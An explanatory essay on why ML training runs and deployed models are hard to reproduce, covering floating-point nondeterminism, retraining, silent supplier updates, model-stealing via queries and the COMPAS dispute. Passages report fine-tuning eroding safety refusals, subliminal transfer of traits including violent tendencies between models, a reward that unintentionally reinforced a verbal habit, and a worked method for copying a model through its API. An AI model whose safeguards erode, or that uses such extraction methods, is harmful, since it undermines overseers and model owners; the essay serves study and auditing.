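Training a network starts from random parameters and shuffles the examples before working through them in small batches, so the parameters change differently in each run. Some methods add more randomness, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. The computer generates the random numbers with a formula that starts from a value called the seed, so an engineer who has recorded the seed and uses the same software can usually reproduce the starting parameters and the order of the examples.

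The seed does not control the arithmetic. Computers store most numbers in floating point, a format with a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. In double precision, which keeps about 16 digits, the representable numbers near 10¹⁶ are 2 apart, so 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds back to 10¹⁶. The result of a sum therefore depends on the order of the additions:

(10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ = 0

(10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 1

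Training consists largely of sums, because each adjustment combines the contributions of many examples. Engineers usually train on graphics processors (GPUs), which split a sum into many parts and compute them at the same time. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the usual fast method for one central operation of language models, each group of threads adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes. The groups finish in a different order from run to run, so the last digits of the total vary too.

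These errors are tiny. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) reports that adding up a million random numbers in different orders gave totals that differed by less than 10⁻¹². But neural network training can amplify a difference this small until it affects the model's decisions.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured how training amplifies tiny differences. They trained a 14-layer network to sort small photographs into ten categories. Then they repeated the run, changing only one starting parameter by the smallest amount the number format allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies were 0.18 points apart after one pass through the data and 10.42 points apart after three. By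 the end of training, the accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.0 and 90.12 percent.

Across 100 runs with one-bit changes, the average pair of networks disagreed on 10.6 percent of the test photographs. The figure was almost the same for runs with completely different starting parameters (10.7 percent), runs with different data orders, and runs that differed only because of ordinary GPU arithmetic (10.5 percent). A checkpoint saved early in training would not have helped much to reproduce a network, because runs that were identical for the first 50 of 500 passes ended up varying in accuracy nearly as much as runs that differed from the start. In linear models, the one-bit changes did not alter any test predictions, but the predictions became unstable when Summers and Dinneen added one layer between the inputs and the output.

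An earlier experiment had shown that fixing the seeds does not make training reproducible. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, trained 50 networks with the same seeds and 50 with different ones. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.020 with the same seeds and 0.027 with different ones, so they concluded that GPU arithmetic accounts for about 74 percent of the variation. That figure is high because it compares standard deviations. Such shares are usually calculated from variance, which gives 55 percent. Dividing the variation into shares may not make sense, because Summers and Dinneen found that any one source produces nearly the full amount by itself.

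Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small network 1,000 times on a set of 2,708 scientific papers, keeping the inputs identical and letting the order of only one kind of addition vary. After ten passes through the data, they had 1,000 different sets of parameters with similar losses. The models' outputs differed by only about 4 parts in a million on average, so different parameters need not mean different decisions. But in long training runs of deeper networks, rounding errors have many more steps in which to grow.

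### How many decisions change

Reruns that are almost equally accurate can still differ substantially, because they can make a similar number of mistakes on different cases. In Summers and Dinneen's test on 10,000 photographs, a typical run was within about 20 correct answers of the mean, yet the average pair of runs gave different answers for more than 1,000 photographs.

The same contrast appears in other image tasks. In the table below, the figures for the 50-layer and the pre-trained networks come from D'Amour and colleagues, and the others from Summers and Dinneen.

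| Task and network | Average accuracy | Standard deviation, in points | Share of cases on which two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, small network | 99.1% | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Small photographs, 14 layers | 90.0% | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| ImageNet, 18 layers | 71.9% | 0.10 | 20.7% |
| ImageNet, 50 layers | 75.9% | 0.11 | 16.0% |
| ImageNet, large pre-trained network | 86.2% | 0.09 | 6.4% |

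Two models can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. In these experiments, it was between roughly a quarter and a half of that limit. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) illustrates this limit with two fine-tuned language models that are both 60 percent accurate but agree on only 20 percent of cases. Models have much more room to disagree when predicting who will reoffend than when reading digits, because even the best models are often wrong about reoffending. Unfamiliar inputs also increase disagreement. When D'Amour and colleagues gave their 50-layer networks photographs of objects in varied settings, accuracy fell to 26 percent and the average pair disagreed on 51 percent of the photographs.

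Recent studies of tabular data, the format most lenders use for their files, have similar findings. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports ambiguity of up to about 50 percent among models with similar accuracy. Varying the data order or dropout produced the largest Rashomon sets, but larger sets did not always have higher ambiguity, so the number of alternative models is a poor measure of how many people they affect. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) found that, in simulated and clinical data, a person's predicted risk varied more between neural networks than between logistic regressions.

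The reply is stronger for people far from the cut-off. An applicant with a 60 percent chance of default would probably get the same answer from every rerun, while one at 10.5 percent might not. A different score may also not change the outcome if a person makes the final decision. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), research on this subject generally does not test whether conflicting scores change what human decision-makers do.

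Averaging predictions would also help. When Summers and Dinneen averaged the predictions of 20 networks, two such groups disagreed on only 2.0 percent of photographs, though each group took 20 times as much training as a single network. Still, the applicant's complaint concerns one decision, and the lender can't assume that a rerun would repeat it just because the average result barely changes.

### What deterministic training costs

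In 2020, Morin and Willetts thought that repeating a run exactly would probably require resetting the graphics processor to a known state, which customers sharing cloud machines could not do. Engineers now usually solve the problem by making the threads add their parts in a fixed order. In the experiment by Shanmugavelu and colleagues, a fixed order removed all the variation but lengthened training from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds. They also found that the software's documentation was unreliable about which functions could run deterministically.

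Large developers can now train deterministically with less loss of speed. Qiang and colleagues report that a fixed order slows one compute-intensive step of language-model training by up to 37.9 percent, because threads have to wait. They made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times faster by rearranging the work so that fewer threads wait. They describe deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a large language model, reports deterministic training with minimal loss of speed. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), engineers have also made reinforcement learning fully reproducible.

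Even with deterministic settings, a training run repeats exactly only on the same kind of machine. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) reports that the same software version, seed and deterministic settings produced different models on three types of GPU. The types differ in their number of computing units and their memory layout, so they divide up the sums differently. A lender that replaces its machines may be unable to repeat its old runs.

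Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed this dependence as well in *OPEN-1B*. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, using arithmetic routines that return exactly the same bits on ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs. The routines compute every sum in one fixed order and never multiply and add with a single rounding, because only some chips can do that. They also treat extremely small numbers as zero on all machines, because Apple's GPUs do. Each random number is calculated directly from the seed and its position in the sequence, and the order of the training text does not depend on how many machines share the work.

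Training this way processed text at about a fifth of the speed of ordinary software on the same six machines, which had eight GPUs each. To avoid slowing it further, Donaghy and colleagues used coarse 8-bit numbers, and by the end the model's loss differed by about 0.2 from that of an ordinary 16-bit version. A lender that always uses the same hardware can do without most of these measures.

Deterministic training makes the result repeatable, but the result still depends on an arbitrary choice of seed. If the lender sets the seed to 1, it can produce the same network as often as it likes, but a seed of 2 would have given it a different network that might treat the applicant differently. The lender can also reproduce the original network this way only if it had switched determinism on before the original run. If it trained the May network in the fast mode, nobody recorded the order in which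 the threads finished, and a deterministic run in November would most likely produce a different network.

### What to save

The simplest way to restore a rule exactly is to save the finished model. The lender needs to keep the final parameters, the code that defines the network, the code that turns an application into inputs, and the cut-off. At two bytes each, a billion parameters need only 2 gigabytes of storage. With these files and the original application, the lender can apply the May rule again, although some systems give different outputs even when the parameters stay the same.

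If the parameters are gone, the lender can get them back exactly only by repeating a deterministic run, and it needs a much longer list of things:

- the training data as they stood at the time, in the order in which the run used them
- the starting parameters, including those of any network it bought from another company
- the training code, all settings and every seed
- the versions of the software libraries
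- the type and number of processors, and the way the run divided the work among them

The last item is easy to overlook. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) treats such low-level choices as a source of variation separate from the seed, because they change the floating-point arithmetic even when the seed is fixed. For logistic regression, the data, code and settings are normally enough to reproduce the rule, since small differences in arithmetic do not grow.

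Starting from a checkpoint saved partway through the run reduces how much of it must be repeated, but only if the lender saved more than the parameters. Many training procedures keep running averages of earlier adjustments, which affect the next one. The run must also resume at the right place in the data. Just to record that place, Donaghy and colleagues saved the number of documents taken from each source and passes made through it, the state of the random number generator and the text waiting for the next batch. They kept a checkpoint every 100 steps.

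These intermediate records are also useful to a lender that still has the finished model. The final parameters are enough to restore the rule, but explaining how it arose requires evidence about that particular run. Even estimates of which borrowers influenced the rule can change from one run to the next.

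## How retraining and reuse of model outputs change a rule over time

So far, the lender has only had to restore the result of one training run. Suppose it also has a chatbot that answers applicants' questions, built on a supplier's language model. The supplier first pretrained the network to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, then fine-tuned it on sample answers and trained it further with reinforcement learning. It may also have made a cheaper version by distillation, which trains one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Every quarter, the lender fine-tunes the resulting model further on its own customer conversations. Each stage starts from the parameters produced by the previous one, except distillation, which may start with a new network.

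An engineer who has the checkpoints from before and after a training stage can subtract one from the other to get the exact change in every parameter. But the effect of that change on the output can depend on changes made in other stages. For example, a tiny network might multiply its input by a and then by b. Both parameters start at 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 1. One stage raises a to 3 and a later stage raises b to 2, so the same input now gives 6. The change to a alone would have added 2 to the output and the change to b alone would have added 1, but together they add 5. The extra 2 comes from the combination of the changes and can't be attributed to either stage alone. Real networks contain long chains of such multiplications.

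### Why order matters

Imagine a model with a single parameter, θ, which starts at 0. Each training stage has a target and moves θ halfway from its current value to that target. If the targets are 4 and then 0, θ rises to 2 and falls back to 1. If they are 0 and then 4, θ stays at 0 and then rises to 2. The same two targets have produced different models. For any first target t₁ and second target t₂:

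θ = t₁/4 + t₂/2

An engineer who finds θ = 1 can't tell whether the targets were 4 and 0, 2 and 1, or 0 and 2. With a record of the targets and their order, she could at least calculate how much each one contributed to the result, because each has a fixed share. She couldn't do this for the training stages of a neural network, because its adjustments depend on one another.

If every stage of training continued until θ reached its target, only the last target would affect the final rule. This is roughly what happens when the lender refits its one-input regression each quarter. The new rule depends only on the latest records, although the previous rule affected which borrowers are in them. If a network instead continues training from last quarter's parameters, its new parameters may still be influenced by every earlier quarter.

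Order also affects safety training, which teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites an experiment by Ung and colleagues in which a model fine-tuned for safety and for another task lost more of its safety training when the other task came second. According to the same paper, Qi and colleagues found that even harmless fine-tuning data can weaken a model's safeguards. They attribute this to safety training mainly affecting the first few words of an answer, which later training can easily change. If the lender's files list its fine-tuning datasets but not their order, they omit a possible reason the chatbot stopped refusing certain requests.

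### Forgetting

Researchers call the extreme case catastrophic forgetting. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) defines it as a sharp drop in performance on past tasks after training on new data, and explains that the updates can overwrite weights used for those tasks. For example, a chatbot fine-tuned only on loan conversations might get worse at general reasoning.

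A model can perform worse on a task after retraining and still have the ability to do it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarizes work by Kotha and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning skews a model's inference about which task it faces but does not erase its abilities. The severity of forgetting also varies widely. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting in large pretrained robot-control models that learned a series of tasks by reinforcement learning. Forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one of several conditions, including the large pretrained model.

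Suppose an applicant complains in November that the chatbot told her in May that card balances don't matter. A correct answer from the chatbot in November is weak evidence against her, because the two rounds of fine-tuning in between may have changed its answer. If Kotha and colleagues are right, a differently worded question might still bring out the old one.

### One change, many effects

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) call this kind of problem the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change, a retrained model may give different weights to all the others. Adding or removing an input can have the same effect, as can changing a learning setting or the way data is selected.

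A change outside the model can also alter decisions when nobody retrains it. Sculley and colleagues warn about input signals that another team corrects without notice. Suppose the credit bureau has always reported card balances 10 percent too low, and the lender fitted its regression to those figures. The file shows $1,440 for an applicant who owes $1,600. The model gives her a default probability of 6.1 percent, and the lender accepts her. If the bureau then fixes its mistake, the file shows $1,600, her default probability rises to 13.6 percent, and the lender refuses her. Her debt, the parameters and the cut-off have not changed, so an investigator who compared only the model before and after the correction would find no difference.

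Such effects spread further when one model feeds another. The lender might build a small model that corrects the main score for self-employed applicants. Sculley and colleagues call a series of such models a correction cascade, and point out that improving one of them can make the whole system worse. The team that maintains the score may not know who else uses it. If the marketing department reads loan scores from a log file to decide who gets an offer, every retraining also changes the marketing rule. Anyone trying to explain why someone got no offer would first have to discover that marketing used the scores.

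Fine-tuning a model on one kind of text can also change its output on other kinds. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned the language model Llama 3 on 1,000 examples of computer code, then compared how the original and fine-tuned models continued passages from Wikipedia. Even after one pass through the code examples, a statistical test could tell the two models apart more than half the time. Gao and colleagues conclude that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one kind of text.

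### How OpenAI traced the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains how the company traced a strange habit through several generations of its models. It reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, the models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI first measured ChatGPT's use of "goblin" and "gremlin" in November 2025. Users had complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so employees were checking its answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked them to include the word. By comparing word counts from before and after the launch of GPT-5.1, they found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The timing suggested that the increase came from the new model, but they could not tell from it what in the training was responsible, and the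 increase did not seem alarming.

Mentions of the creatures became more common with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI divided ChatGPT's traffic by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as without it. This comparison depended on a record of the personality setting behind each response. OpenAI also had the written instructions for Nerdy, which asked for playful language. These explained part of the pattern, but not why goblins had become more common from one model to the next.

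The company therefore looked at reinforcement learning. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 percent of the audited datasets. For this comparison, OpenAI needed the training outputs and the separate scores from each reward, since a combined score could have hidden which reward was responsible. The comparison did not directly measure how much the reward's preference for these words changed the model.

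The reward alone did not explain why goblins also appeared when users had not chosen Nerdy, because training had applied it only with the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without those instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If mentions doubled with Nerdy, for instance, they roughly doubled without it, though from a lower level. This comparison relied on a record of outputs from different points in training.

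OpenAI writes that the evidence "suggests" that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to other settings. The inference is reasonable, but another change in training could have raised both rates together. Repeating the training without the reward and counting mentions of goblins again would test it more directly, though OpenAI's account does not mention such a run.

OpenAI also searched the fine-tuning data for its next model, GPT-5.5, and found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as other tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward makes creature words more common, engineers reuse the model's outputs as fine-tuning data, and the next round of training strengthens the habit. The search confirmed only that the words were in the data. To confirm the rest of the loop, an investigator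 would also need to know which model wrote each example and how the new model would have behaved without those examples.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, after which creature mentions in one version of GPT-5.4 dropped. It also removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered those words out of its training data. The training changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This increase is consistent with a habit that no longer depended on the original Nerdy instructions.

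As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex forbidding talk of goblins and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question (The Decoder, *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*). OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without this instruction. Someone who saw only the ordinary Codex outputs might conclude that retraining had removed the habit of mentioning creatures, when the instruction was suppressing it.

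OpenAI chose to reward a playful personality but says it unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors, so goblins would probably not have appeared in a record of who approved the reward. The investigation was easier because "goblin" is a rare word that a computer can count. If the lender's chatbot had learned to discourage certain applicants through its tone, investigators might have had no single word to search for.

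### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues (2025) described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs even though searching those outputs for words related to the trait would find nothing. The researchers instructed a teacher model to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. Hughes (2026) wrote in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, a news report on the study, that the student chose owls as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent normally. Violent tendencies also passed from one model to another, although the training data contained no references to violence.

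The effect generally requires the teacher and student to start from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation based on steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal values to push its behavior in some direction. The researchers found that an instruction such as "You love cats" has nearly the same effect as adding one such vector. The vector slightly changes which numbers the teacher writes, and a student trained to imitate those numbers acquires a similar vector, which also changes how it talks about cats. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the effect on the student nearly disappeared. Other models represent cats differently, so training on the same numbers does not push them in the same direction.

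The method of fine-tuning matters too. Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original matrix of parameters W₀ and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r limits how complex the change can be, and α sets its size. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 10,000 number lists from a teacher model that favored wolves. The student model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before this training, and afterwards in 1.0 percent at rank 2, 50.4 percent at rank 32 and 10.3 percent at rank 512. In their experiments, the effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also largely depended on using the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) in training and testing. At rank 32, testing with an empty system prompt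 reduced the figure from 50.4 to 12.9 percent.

Nief and colleagues therefore consider subliminal learning a fragile artifact. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training. These findings make it less likely that traits routinely spread whenever model outputs are reused, but they do not rule out the effect in commercial systems. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not publish the details of its method.

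A student model can acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) compared teachers instructed to love cats with teachers instructed to hate them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42 percent of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39 percent, compared with 8 percent for the original model. The students had acquired the topic, but mostly without the attitude. Attitude mattered much more for the color crimson, which students named as their favorite 65 percent of the time if the teacher loved it and 3 percent if the teacher hated it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found strong transfer between similar traits, such as related colors. An investigator who finds that a student is fond of cats therefore can't safely infer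 what instruction the teacher had.

The trait leaves traces that a person reading the numbers would not see. Amjith and colleagues identified nearly every student's trait by translating the change in the student's parameters into words, which required the original model but not the training data. They cite Hu and colleagues, who recovered a teacher's trait from the number lists by searching over possible prompts. Without such methods, the simplest protection is to record which model generated each piece of training data and under what instructions.

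Even that record might not be enough, because a later investigator with all the training data would still need to know which parts of it counted in training. *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers* (Long and Paulo, 2026) describes a similar effect produced without a teacher. The researchers fine-tuned models on random numbers but left selected numbers out of the loss, so the models did not learn to predict them. By choosing which numbers to leave out, they could change a model's stated favorite animal. The numbers that worked best varied between models, and even between seeds and data orders.

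### When the supplier changes the model

The lender may not have its chatbot's parameters. Many companies send each question over the internet to a model that a supplier runs. If the lender does this, the supplier can change the chatbot without telling the lender.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) were among the first to measure such changes, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They asked GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. The March 2023 version was right 84.0 percent of the time and the June version 51.1 percent. GPT-3.5 improved from 49.6 to 76.2 percent over the same period. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, which GPT-4 wrote out in March but not in June, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. The June version called almost every number composite, which was correct for half of them. When the prompt did not ask for reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy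 fell only from 59.6 to 51.0 percent, so most of the original drop came from the missing steps and not from a loss of mathematical knowledge. The comparison was straightforward because OpenAI offered both versions under separate dates.

A year later, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints where companies ran Llama models for customers. Meta had released the parameters, so the researchers could generate reference answers themselves. Answers from 11 of the endpoints had a different distribution from the reference answers. Possible reasons include fine-tuning and quantization, which stores parameters with fewer digits to save money.

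Outsiders can't make their own reference answers for a model with secret parameters, but they can compare an endpoint with its own past. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, did this with the single letter "x" as the prompt. Before a language model writes a word or part of a word, known as a token, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest ones. These vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers averaged them over many requests. If āᵢ is the average for token i in each of two periods, and n is the number of tokens, the difference between the periods is:

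S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|

In laboratory tests, this measure could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, although LoRA was harder to detect because it changes the parameters much less. The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. When the researchers asked four providers about suspected changes, two did not answer and two declined to give details.

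Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a test that detects changes in a model using only the text of its answers. They did not rely on log probabilities because only 23 percent of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace returned them. The test uses prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the answer. At the lowest randomness setting, most prompts always produce the same first token, but these prompts sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change in the model's parameters can break the tie, after which only one of the tokens appears. They found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. A public changelog directly confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a different and larger one.

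Companies that resell access to another company's model may secretly substitute a cheaper one. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) compares the reseller's answers with those from the official endpoint. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) also considers resellers that swap the model on only some requests. If a reseller does so on one request in ten, there is a 12 percent chance that 20 test requests will all miss the substitute. Sensitive tests can also flag honest companies. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that a model can legitimately run in several configurations, and requires a test to raise a false alarm on any honest endpoint no more than 10 percent of the time.

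All of these tests have to start before the change they are meant to detect. To find out in November whether its supplier has changed the chatbot since May, the lender needs the answers the chatbot gave in May to the same test prompts. It could easily store a few answers every day, but they would show only that something had changed, not what the chatbot would have told a particular applicant.

The supplier's version names offer limited help. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that affects users without a disclosure tied to a named version and date. It reviews nine companies that offer their own models. All nine used versioned names, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one described in its safety evaluation. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months.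 Even a fixed model can behave differently if the supplier changes the system prompt, safety filters or request routing.

A system's behavior can also change without its supplier knowing. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs that degraded answers from Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to one model. A version history that listed only deliberate updates would not have recorded them.

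The hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployed version by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, and keeps old versions available. If the lender had stored the hash in May, it could have checked in November that it was testing the same version. Other providers may withdraw a model entirely. Anthropic stopped offering Claude 3 Haiku directly in April 2026, while Amazon listed it until September 10. A lender that used it through Amazon in May could not have repeated an applicant's conversation on the same service in November.

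## Working out a rule from the finished model

If the lender still has its May model, it can replay the applicant's case. It may also want to know how the model treats everyone else, which is the function question. How well anyone can answer that question depends on their access to the model. An outsider may only be able to submit applications and read the results, while the lender's engineers can inspect every parameter.

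### Recovering a rule with queries

If a model has few enough inputs, an investigator can recover its complete rule without inspecting its internals, by recording its output for every possible combination of inputs. If the lender's form had only 20 yes/no questions, there would be 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible applications, and a computer that scores 1,000 of them a second could tabulate them all in under 18 minutes. But each added question doubles the number of cases. With 30 questions the job takes 12 days, and with 50 it takes more than 35,000 years. Many real inputs, such as a card balance, also have far more than two possible values.

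An analyst who knows the form of the rule needs far fewer queries. Rearranging the formula for logistic regression puts the weights in a simple sum:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, the weights and the constant. Each query gives one equation, so d + 1 queries are enough if no equation can be derived from the others. The lender's regression, with one input, needs two queries. For a balance of $1,000, the model returns a default probability of 0.5752 percent, which makes the left side of the equation −5.152. For $2,000, it returns 58.58 percent, which makes the left side 0.347. The left side rises by 5.499 per $1,000, so the weight is about 0.0055 per dollar and the constant is about −10.65.

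Tramèr and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, used this method to copy logistic regressions that they had trained on a range of datasets. The copies made the same predictions as the originals on every test case. A copy took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, which would have cost less than $0.10 on Google's prediction service at the time. The number of queries does not depend on how much data was used to train the original. Neural networks took more work to copy. A small one with 2,225 parameters required 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96 percent of test cases. The equations for a network are not linear, so solving them can also give parameters that don't quite match the original's.

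Recovering the rule this way depends on an assumption about its form. Two points determine a line only if the analyst already knows that it is a line. A network could return the same probabilities at $1,000 and $2,000 and a very different one at $1,500. The analyst can test the assumption by checking a few more balances, but must still rely on it for the balances nobody checks. The method also needs precise probabilities. If the lender's website answers only "accepted" or "refused", the analyst can locate the threshold of about $1,537 but can't recover the weight and constant, because countless pairs would produce the same threshold.

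### Why the COMPAS scores did not settle the argument

Outsiders often can't choose which cases a model scores. When journalists at ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, they used a public-records request to get the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and matched them with criminal records. They could see how COMPAS had scored these defendants but couldn't run it on invented ones.

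Anyone with the scores and outcomes could calculate the racial gap in false alarms without knowing the formula. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, 44.9 percent of Black defendants who did not reoffend within two years had a medium or high score, compared with 23.5 percent of white defendants.

To find out whether race made a difference to the score itself, the journalists fitted their own logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants. It used race, sex, age, prior offenses, the seriousness of the charge and later reoffending to predict whether a defendant got a medium or high score. For a white man between 25 and 45 who has no prior offenses, faces a felony charge and does not reoffend, the regression predicts a 17.9 percent chance of a medium or high score. For a Black man with the same record, the chance is 25.9 percent, which makes him "45 percent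 more likely" to get such a score, as ProPublica reported.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) disputed this in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*. The practitioners' guide from Northpointe, the company that owns COMPAS, describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of the defendant's age, age at first arrest and three scales built from a questionnaire. If the score were calculated that way, the lowest scores at each age should belong to people with no other factors raising their scores, and fall on a straight line when plotted against age. In the Broward data they fell on a curve. The researchers estimated that one more year of age lowers the violence score by 0.205 at age 20 but by only 0.025 at age 60.

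They then subtracted this age effect from every score and tried to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Including race hardly improved the predictions. Their best method had a typical error of 0.439 with race and 0.450 without it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, and that ProPublica had wrongly assumed a linear effect of age.

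That criticism does not quite fit the regression ProPublica published, which has no linear age term. But the regression sorts defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45 and over 45), and these have a similar weakness. By Rudin and colleagues' formula, the violence score falls by 0.92 between the ages of 18 and 24, within one band, and by only 0.14 between 24 and 26, across the boundary between bands. Black defendants in Broward County tended to be younger, so the regression's race coefficient may well include some of the effect of age.

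The reconstruction also had gaps. The researchers had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, some of which may be closely related to race. They also found surprisingly little connection between criminal history and the score. Northpointe replied that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. The connection became somewhat clearer when they switched to arrests, as they acknowledge in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020). Northpointe also called the formula in its guide "clearly informal" and said that transformations of the inputs were beyond the guide's scope. The researchers took this as a sign that they had been right about age.

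Outsiders were not sure how many inputs COMPAS used to calculate its risk scores. Critics often said 137, the number of items collected for COMPAS. COMPAS's developer, by then renamed equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of these items identify a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues later put the number of inputs to the violence score at no more than 26.

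Later studies also disagreed. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) lists some that found evidence of racial bias in models fitted to the COMPAS scores, and one that found no dependence on race except through age and criminal history. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) considers a whole class of models that predict the scores well, rather than a single one, and calculates the least and the most that any of them relies on race and sex. This range reflects the uncertainty better than a single estimate would, but it includes COMPAS's own reliance only if the class contains a model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

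Race was not an input to COMPAS, so the argument was about whether other inputs stood in for it. To settle that, someone would have to change one answer on a questionnaire, keep the rest the same and see how the score changed. Outsiders could not do this, and the public files lacked many of the answers. Northpointe says that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its inputs and scoring process, but that access does not extend to the people being scored. Rudin and colleagues describe a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, who noticed a mistake on his COMPAS form only after he was denied parole. Rerunning the calculation with the corrected answer would have shown whether the mistake had affected his score, but he could not do this because the calculation was secret.

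### Explaining one decision at a time

The lender can query its own model as often as it likes, but a network with hundreds of inputs has too many possible cases to tabulate and no simple formula to solve for. Engineers therefore often settle for explaining a single decision, and there are two common ways to do this.

The first is a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complicated one. An engineer makes many altered copies of an application, runs them through the network and fits a readable model, such as a weighted sum, to the results. Copies that closely resemble the original usually count for more in the fit. The surrogate's weights then serve as the explanation.

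Suppose only two facts about an applicant matter: whether she has a high card balance and whether she has recently changed jobs. There are then four cases, few enough to list. If all four are weighted equally, the best-fitting sum is 1.75 percent, plus 9.5 percentage points for a high balance and 6.5 for a new job.

| Applicant | Network's default probability | Surrogate's default probability |
|---|---|---|
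| Low balance, same job | 4% | 1.75% |
| High balance, same job | 9% | 11.25% |
| Low balance, new job | 6% | 8.25% |
| High balance, new job | 20% | 17.75% |

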